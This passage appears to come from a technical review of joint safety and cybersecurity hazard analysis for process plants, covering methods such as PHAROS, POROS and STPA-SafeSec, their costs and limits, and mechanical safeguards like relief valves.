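A blind trial would be more convincing. According to *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, EPRI ran one on a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system to see which of several hazard analysis methods could identify an accident. No equivalent trial appears to have been published for joint safety and security methods. In such a trial, separate teams would analyse the same plant without knowing which attacks the organisers had in mind.

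A physical test is another way to check an analysis. In *Application of STPA-SafeSec for a cyber-attack impact analysis of NPPs* (2021), Shin, Choi and colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute used a related method together with a test bed for a nuclear plant's condensate water system. The Bologna papers contain only worked examples by the methods' developers, who did not carry out the attacks on equipment. These examples show that an analyst can use PHAROS and POROS to produce a sensible list, but not that the list is complete or that another team would produce the same one.

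### Cost, expertise and results that age

Joint analysis takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives as one drawback of STPA that the number of items to analyse can grow exponentially, and proposes using language models for the repetitive parts. Models have improved greatly since then, so they may now be able to list many of the items. Somebody who knows the plant still has to check the list, particularly where the drawings are out of date.

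The Bologna researchers say that PHAROS and POROS can be cumbersome in large plants and may miss consequences that spread from one section to another. Their newer version, POROS 2.0, scores each scenario by its effect on the whole plant and drops the minor ones early. On another offshore gas platform, this reduced 52 scenarios to 29. One scenario it kept, which a purely local analysis would have dropped, was a burst oil-water separator that would cost about $0.5 million to repair but $17 million in lost production. The researchers do not report how many hours the new version saved, and the original POROS already allowed a similar cut-off.

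Expertise for combined analysis may be harder to find than money. A typical POROS team has six members, including process, control and safety engineers. Adding attack trees requires someone who understands intrusions, and few people know both safety and security. Operators' behaviour is another area of expertise, and *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework* notes that methods for studying it rarely connect to system hazards or cyber threats. Regulators need training as well. NRC held six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum to introduce its staff to STPA and collect their views on its benefits and limits.

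A small company can reduce the effort by adding the reverse questions to a HAZOP it has to do anyway, since POROS can reuse the plant sections and many of the results. It could also start with the two or three events most likely to kill someone. That would miss some dangers, but it would be much better than planning a full analysis and never starting it.

No list of threats will be complete, as the long checklist in the mine study illustrates. PHAROS avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require analysts to name the attacker or the software flaw. The analysts can still omit an unwanted event, and a low severity score can remove one that matters. EN 50742's threat analysis has a similar weakness, since it starts from hazards that the maker has already found.

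Different parts of an analysis also need updating at different times. A new software flaw can make an attack tree out of date overnight, but it does not change how quickly the reactor heats up with the feed valve open. The worksheet stays valid until someone changes the process, the equipment or the control logic. Owners should therefore review the network side whenever a serious vulnerability appears, and the physical side whenever they modify the plant.

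IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020) gave formal guidance on coordinating safety and security from the first concept to decommissioning, including how to resolve conflicts. It was a provisional specification with a maximum life of four years, and IEC withdrew it in January 2025.

### Protections that no network command can disable

A mechanical safeguard can work even if nobody predicted the attack. The reactor's relief valve opens under pressure whether the cause is a stuck valve, a technician's mistake or malware nobody has seen before. It also remains just as effective when attackers get better tools.

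Such protections can make accidents much rarer. In the earlier example, one successful combined attack every 1,000 years meant an accident just as often. Suppose a relief valve of adequate size fails to open one time in 100. If the intruder cannot affect the valve, its failure is independent of the attack, so the two figures can again be multiplied, and attacks that raise the pressure would cause one accident in 100,000 years. The figures are illustrative, but no improvement to the trip's own hardware could have a similar effect.

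The size of the valve is the main uncertainty. Engineers typically size it for a standard set of faults that excludes malicious manipulation, and the Bologna researchers want them to add the attacks their methods identify. A larger valve also needs somewhere safe to discharge. Even then, a reaction that speeds up as it heats up may produce gas faster than the valve can release it.

Mechanical protection also covers only some dangers. In the 2023 analysis of the gas platform, relief valves could counter three of the eight routes to a release and none of those that involved overfilling. The plate in the reactor's feed pipe limits how fast reactant enters, but it would not prevent overheating if the cooling failed. The owner would also have to replace the plate to raise production, which some owners will not accept.

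These devices can corrode, stick or clog, so they need regular inspection. A person on site can still tamper with them. Some also depend on the control system in ways that are easy to miss. If the pipe to the relief valve contains a shut-off valve that the control system can close, an intruder in that system can disable the protection without touching the relief valve. The engineers should trace that pipe on the drawings and then check it in the plant.
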